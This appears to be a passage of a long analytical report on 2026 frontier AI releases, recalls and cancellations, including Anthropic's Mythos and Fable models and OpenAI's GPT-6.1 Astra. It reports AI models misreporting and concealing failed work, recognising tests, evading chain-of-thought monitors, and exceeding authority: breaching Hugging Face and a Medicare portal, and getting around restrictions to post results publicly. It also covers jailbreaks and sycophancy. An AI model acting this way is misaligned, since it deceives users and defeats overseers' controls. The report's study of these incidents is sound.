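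In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new participants included suppliers of power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### How long the head start lasted

A comparable model was generally available within 36 days of the announcement. On 13 May, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use it. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack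 on a company's network, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

The best window in the game by Landolt and colleagues was 168 days, which would have lasted until 22 September.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on general sale | 13 May at the latest | 36 |
| Anthropic's public release of a similar model that blocks cybersecurity requests | 9 June | 63 |
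| End of the modelled window | 22 September | 168 |
| Anthropic's expansion of access for security professionals | 6 October | 182 |

The 36 days are the fairest comparison with the modelled window, because the window in the game closes when attackers get a model as good as the defenders'. The comparison is still rough, because some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Ordinary GPT-5.5 users also presumably couldn't use all of the model's skills, since OpenAI ran a separate programme that gave vetted security professionals looser safeguards. Even twice 36 days, though, would be less than half of 168 days.

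Few patches can take full effect in 36 days. If a rollout took nine weeks, as in the game by Landolt and colleagues, a patch that a company shipped on the day of the announcement would have reached only 57% of users by 13 May, 36 days later. Under Commey's formula with its baseline rates, defenders would have a 0.21 probability of finishing in time with a 36-day window, compared with 0.58 with a 168-day window.

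Anthropic could not have lengthened this head start by withholding Mythos Preview longer, because OpenAI decided when to release GPT-5.5. In February, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. At the estimated pace, a developer that wanted to give defenders a 168-day head start would need to be more than one doubling ahead of every competitor.

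### Unauthorised users

A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, describes them as members of a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased models. They apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones. Fortune (2026) adds that one was an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company. When Bloomberg published its report, they still had access and had been using the model regularly for two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

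Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence so far that its own systems were affected. The reply suggests that the company had not discovered the problem itself. The users involved gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which a criminal group would not have done.

Anthropic hosted the model, so it could cut off intruders once it knew about them, whereas Stability AI could do nothing after the Stable Diffusion weights leaked. But Commey's formula does not account for such leaks, so the true chance of finishing in time was probably somewhat below 0.21.

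### What defenders fixed

Mozilla provides the clearest evidence that a head start can work. Firefox 150, released two weeks after the announcement, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla blog post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not account for the whole increase.

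The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The advantage of using Mythos was speed. Nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found, but Mozilla fixed them before Anthropic released any model of this class to the public.

Other partners published less. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's initial update of 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update gives no total for the flaws partners fixed, but reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

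Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security company VulnCheck has reviewed this ledger several times. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The May figures come from Anthropic and from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

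| Date of count | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

For September and November, the third column adds the fixed flaws to those still open. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217 fixed and 4,866 open in November.

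VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which puts the share fixed at about 0.6%. This understates what maintainers achieved, because Anthropic hadn't told them about most of the findings. In October, it had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 by hand. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

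That is still very low, and not only because some flaws were reported recently. Maintainers knew about roughly 2,300 of the flaws by early September. Even if all 217 fixes came from that group, they had fixed only 9% of it two months later. The true number of fixes may be higher, because Anthropic has to search for unannounced fixes and may miss some.

The ledger also covers only part of Project Glasswing. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's figures and points out that the ledger leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software. It can't include all of Mozilla's work either, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the ledger's total. The 217 fixes are therefore a poor measure of the whole programme, though they are still a fairly good warning about open-source software.

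VulnCheck also questions the quality of the findings. Anthropic reported that 94.2% proved genuine, but it had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a duplicate can be a genuine flaw, but duplicates give defenders nothing new to fix.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. Under responsible disclosure, the software's maker usually gets 90 days to patch a flaw before anyone publishes it. Landolt and colleagues explain that this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before attackers discover it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out from it how to exploit the flaw. Working out an exploit from a patch used to take attackers days or weeks, but AI has cut that to hours.

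Mythos Preview sped up the search for software flaws much more than the work that follows. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, check whether a fix exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to write and test a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Anthropic's May update gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and the average presumably covers only those 75, so the typical flaw would take longer.

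For comparison, the same update reports that companies using a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to the companies fixing their own code. Many of these flaws may have been minor, but the figure suggests that maintainers lacked time more than a better model. A longer period of exclusive access would have given them a longer list of flaws to fix, which would have helped only if someone also paid for the fixes.

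AI can write patches as well, though not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. The models seldom produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. A maintainer would still have to check AI patches, although six difficult cases don't show how well AI handles routine flaws.

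### Fable 5 and its recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model of this class. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 passes requests for risky help with subjects such as cybersecurity or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes.

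In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, an Anthropic manager told Nolan (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards such a release would need. It had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but seems to have settled for strong ones, since it knowingly set Fable 5 to block many harmless requests. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, as the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch (Nolan, 2026).

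Anthropic says its staff, outside companies and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. It reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets the model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reproduced that code with every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension hardly hindered attackers, who could use other models, but it took Fable 5 away from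 defenders.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

This suspension left a public record of a finding, a repair and a retest result, unlike Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in 2022. But the government forced the suspension, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped voluntarily. The details also come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to describe the fault as minor.

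### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of partners. *OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 public release after request from Trump administration* (Sunil, 2026) reports that two White House offices requested the limit. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but OpenAI said more mildly in public that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

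*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement at length. OpenAI said it limited access because the government asked it to, and cited no test result. It described the safeguards on the largest version as its most robust so far and said it would keep testing during the preview. It hoped to widen access within weeks, and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the public, including people who defend computer systems.

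President Trump had signed an executive order that month asking developers to submit advanced models for review 30 days before release, but officials had not yet worked out the procedure. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favours AI safety, accepted that a government may recall dangerous AI models, but called the handling of Fable 5 "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Anthropic took a similar position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), supporting a power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

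Carson's criticism also applies to GPT-5.6. A government can weigh threats that a company knows nothing about, and it doesn't profit from the model's sales. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials turned a customer away for security reasons or political ones.

Three months later, on 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). "Safety concerns" could mean anything from a failed test to an unfinished filter, so the label alone is weak evidence of safety work. Google left open a later release, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. When Anthropic compared its newest models with competitors' in November, it used a different Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, possibly because Argon was still restricted.

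### One model with two sets of safeguards

By November 2026, Anthropic normally released its strongest models in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, while security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

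The public no longer has to wait for a better coding assistant just because the same model could help an attacker. On a test of scientific research tasks, the two versions of the model, Fable and Mythos, scored 74.6% and 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to requests that Fable's safeguards blocked.

But the arrangement relies heavily on those safeguards. In April, an attacker needed an account to reach Mythos Preview, whereas an attacker with an ordinary Fable account is already using the underlying model and only has to get past the filters. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

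Even Anthropic's less powerful models now rely on filters. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards on, scored 67.6% on one of the company's cybersecurity tests with those safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. Developers had complained about interruptions, and some wanted to rely less on Claude as a result. In September, Anthropic changed the safeguards to intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often in cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the safeguards had become more accurate, this is an improvement with no loss of safety. To check, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests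 they missed before and after the change.

### Who benefits from restricted access

Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies a security tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimates that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with companies that make browsers or operating systems, because their fixes protect people without access to the model, but a weaker reason to include a bank that mainly secures its own systems.

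Small open-source projects had less access, although maintainers could apply for the model from the start. In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic offered free scans to any project that signed up. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic attributes its backlog to a shortage of people to check findings. VulnCheck objects that the new service passes this work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still have been ordinary bugs worth fixing, but a volunteer had to read every report to find out.

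Other critics suspected that Anthropic restricted the model to make it sound impressive. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) recounts the debate over whether Mythos Preview was a real turning point or a fairly normal advance that Anthropic had exaggerated. On the day of the announcement, the developer Simon Willison wrote that the risk was credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off (Willison, 2026). Mozilla's fixes and the British tests later supported Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities.

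The restricted release was also partly a sales effort. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, two and a half times what Fable 5 cost at its launch. That income makes the restriction weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety, though Anthropic may still have had good reasons for it. OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-5.5 to everyone doesn't show whether Anthropic was too cautious, because OpenAI may have had better safeguards or taken a greater risk.

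## Cancelled releases and harm from models never released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did worse on safety tests than the one already on sale. This is the clearest case so far of a test result stopping a release. But cancelling or delaying a release only keeps a model from the public. It would not have prevented some of the most serious incidents of 2026, which involved models that OpenAI was still testing or using internally.

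### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive about what it had done and went beyond what the user had authorised. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that it did worse than its predecessor in tests of both behaviours. Ray adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the model didn't check back with the user for further directions.

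An AI agent asked to sort a folder of invoices goes beyond its authority if it also deletes files from another folder. If it can't open half the invoices but reports that it has finished, it deceives the user. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report won't know there is anything to undo.

Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A persistent agent finishes more tasks because it looks for a way around obstacles instead of stopping to ask, but it may also bypass obstacles that are there on purpose, such as a password on somebody else's files. GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence made it worth releasing but probably also contributed to its faults.

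OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than it normally does about a model it releases. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a document on a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, among its recent publications, but none on Astra. Developers publish system cards with the models they release, so a model that fails its tests may never get one. Outsiders know which tests Astra did badly on, but without a system card they can't see how badly it did or what score would have been good enough.

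Some outlets called the decision a cancellation, while Beaumont called it a delay. Both descriptions are reasonable. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to use the same base model for further research. The decision probably did much less harm than the word "cancelled" suggests.

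The cancellation is good evidence that a safety test changed OpenAI's plans. The timing did suit the company, because Altman was calling for the industry to slow down, and the news came a day before he was due to address OpenAI's developer conference and AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But a company that only wanted to look careful could have given a less embarrassing reason than a product that deceives its users. The cancellation is also better evidence than Google's unexplained "safety concerns" about Gemini 4 Argon, because OpenAI said what was wrong.

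### Did the next model fix the faults?

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the cancellation. The card's overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled one. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

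The result for unauthorised actions is fairly encouraging. The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority. If the tests on which GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra include the test of this behaviour, GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Both later models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measure of honest reporting, but these comparisons don't show which of the two was worse. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal failed coding work. Like the GPT-4 percentages, this figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

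OpenAI cancelled one model partly for misreporting its work, then released another that misreported some things more often than GPT-6 Astra did. These decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a lie. But OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for a model it wanted to sell. An outsider couldn't rule this out without knowing the limit OpenAI sets for each fault.

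GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. He is right that the scores are weaker evidence when the model recognises more of the tests, but they don't show that its behaviour in ordinary use got worse. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results.

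### Scientists' reactions

The scientists quoted the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the decision but didn't want to rely only on a company's assurances. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies were willing to stop a release, but said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. He asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided.

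Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may not remove its cause, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI's recent results show why such evidence is needed. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Within weeks, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6 Astra's successor because it overstepped its authority.

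The two findings may come from different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But they show that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. A score of 0% also doesn't rule out a low rate of overstepping. A model that oversteps in 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without doing so.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought slowing down wasn't the point. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also worried about groups of agents, because researchers can't always predict what agents will do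 together by testing each one alone.

The comparison with a car works well for the decision to release, but less well for the period before release. An unreleased AI agent can reach other people's computers from the developer's own, whereas a car with bad brakes is harmless while it stays in the factory.

### Incidents before release

Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that two OpenAI test models breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills internally, and no customer was involved.

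OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on the models it sells would have prevented the incident. The company was judging its own product, but the claim is plausible. Testers often have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so an unreleased model can be more dangerous in the laboratory than it would be after release.

An OpenAI agent also broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Cross also mentions unauthorised access involving the US government.

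The delay in telling Australia shows another difference between internal use and release. Outsiders usually depend on the developer to notice a fault in a model used only internally and to tell them about it, whereas thousands of people can notice a fault in a released model and complain.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a fuller account of a milder case. It describes an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted. Once, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but it also published them on a public website because the task instructions mentioned that site. It took about an hour to find a way around the restrictions that prevented this, whereas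 earlier models had given up.

The results were a harmless improvement to a method for training small AI models. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

After several such incidents, OpenAI stopped staff from using the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that tracks a series of actions and can pause the work, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole series is not. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI gave staff limited access again.

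This is a better record than OpenAI left for GPT-6.1 Astra, since it covers the fault, the repair and the retest. But OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases, and couldn't reproduce them exactly. OpenAI itself also rated every action the monitor missed as low severity. One was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on one machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

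### What a release delay does to internal use

Delaying a release lengthens the period when only the developer has access to the model, unless staff stop using it too. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the public gets it on 1 April, that period is one month. If the developer postpones the release to 1 July, it grows to four months.

The delay doesn't necessarily increase internal use, because staff would normally keep using the model after its release too. But outsiders have to wait longer to examine the model, and the system card and full production safeguards usually come later as well. If the release is cancelled, outsiders may never be able to examine the model.

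The developer can also gain a lead, because its staff can use the unreleased model to help build the next one while competitors and outside researchers have only older models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model could help with AI research, and described it as the first model with this rating that it had released externally. That description doesn't rule out an unreleased model having reached the level earlier. Brinton's estimate that Anthropic's staff had models about five points ahead of its public ones suggests that gaps between internal and public models are normal.

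A release delay still keeps a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it. It also limits exposure to rare faults, since one that appears once in a million tasks will do far more damage with millions of users than with a few hundred employees. But when the danger is that the model itself will act without permission, the developer has to control the model wherever it runs.

### Pauses in training

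The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this evidence and the break-in at Hugging Face as OpenAI's reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI had already paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause perhaps the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

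In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, and only one of these decisions was about a release.

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff use of a long-running research model | Unwanted actions during internal use |
| August | Parts of the work on Astra, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cybersecurity skills |
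| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on authority and honest reporting |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date.

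The pause in September came days after OpenAI disclosed further misbehaviour in testing. The company wrote at the time that the industry hadn't solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Moon's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

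Training resumed after 11 days, which is enough time to disconnect it from the internet but hardly enough to find out why a model tries to get around restrictions. Pausing training still dealt with the danger more directly than cancelling a release, because it stopped the activity during which the model had reached the internet. But OpenAI also paused evaluation, which hindered safety work because it couldn't test its most capable models.

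### Rules for internal use

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

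OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, goes further. It introduces safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it moves from staff use to release.

| Stage | What OpenAI is supposed to do |
|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in an isolated environment with no live internet connection |
| Staff use | Test the model's alignment and monitor its behaviour closely |
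| Release | Protect against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale |

During research, OpenAI's strongest models continually check for gaps in the isolation that keeps models off the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese-language article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

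The 35-second shutdown is short compared with the hour that the long-running model needed to get around its restrictions, but it begins only when someone gives the order. If nobody notices the problem until the next morning, it matters little whether the shutdown takes 35 seconds or five minutes. How quickly OpenAI detects unwanted actions would be a more useful figure.

The most important addition is the first review, before staff use the model, because a review before release comes too late to prevent harm the model does while staff are using it. The earlier review can prevent some of that harm. If the release date stays the same, it also shortens the period when only the developer has access to the model. The minimum wait before internal use that annawang proposed would have the same effect. Neither would have been enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.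 Preventing that requires isolation that works from the start.

Outside safety tests often come too late to make a company's internal use of a model safer. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said outsiders had finished their tests only after broad internal deployment. Another said it had completed some kinds of outside tests before that point, including all those for scheming and offensive cybersecurity skills.

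OpenAI also enforces its own rules. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI describes its legal duties in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can presumably change those additional rules whenever it likes. That is a good reason for the independent oversight that Barez wanted, which would have to begin before staff start using a model.

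A company that restrains its internal work while its competitors don't may also fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position and proposed common rules for all leading developers. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building systems beyond an agreed level of ability, and the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Unlike a release delay, these rules would apply during development. But OpenAI didn't specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

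## What developers report learning from deployed systems

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests it ran before release, but it has long argued that such tests aren't enough and that some lessons come only from public use. OpenAI's early 2025 page *How we think about safety and alignment* explains this approach, which it calls iterative deployment.

OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any mental task, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which is how OpenAI now explains its caution over GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. If so, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

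OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt and to let people benefit from AI, which are reasons to release a model even if the developer learns nothing. The claim that developers learn from deployment is easier to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published many of their lessons. A convincing lesson should include what the developer expected, what it found and what it changed.

### Early lessons from GPT-3

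OpenAI opened its API to outside developers in June 2020 and offered GPT-3 to a small group first. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the next two years:

| What OpenAI expected | What it found | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations, misleading political content and malware | Also spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies | It widened its detection of misuse |
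| Propagandists would want long texts, so it capped the length of answers | The caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules | It began to worry more about short posts that spread misleading content |
| Academic benchmarks would help it measure safety | They often didn't reflect the risks it saw in use | It built its own tests and filters |

The medical spam was new to OpenAI, which had studied malicious uses of AI with outside experts since 2018 but had focused on the wrong kinds of users. A laboratory can test only for misuse that someone has thought of, so it can miss what spammers find by trying anything that might make money.

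But OpenAI's finding doesn't show that spam was more common than propaganda, because spam may be easier to catch. A spammer sends many similar requests, which is fairly easy to notice, while a careful propagandist who asks for a few political posts looks much like any other customer. OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors but didn't break the number down by type of misuse, and it asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

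The original fear also came early but was not wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

OpenAI needed examples of real use to see the flaws in some benchmarks. Some measured only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others put everything under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking GPT-3 to write text. But OpenAI didn't necessarily need the whole public to supply those examples.

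OpenAI could have learned one of its lessons without deploying a model. It admitted that it filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it could have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. But it already knew that language models could produce abusive text, which was one of its reasons for withholding GPT-2.

### The update that flattered users

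On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through the company's checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. It had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against the good test results, and it decided to launch based on the results.

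One cause of the sycophancy was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so training on their ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and spent most of Monday and Tuesday restoring the previous version. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions. It also planned an extra opt-in trial phase for users.

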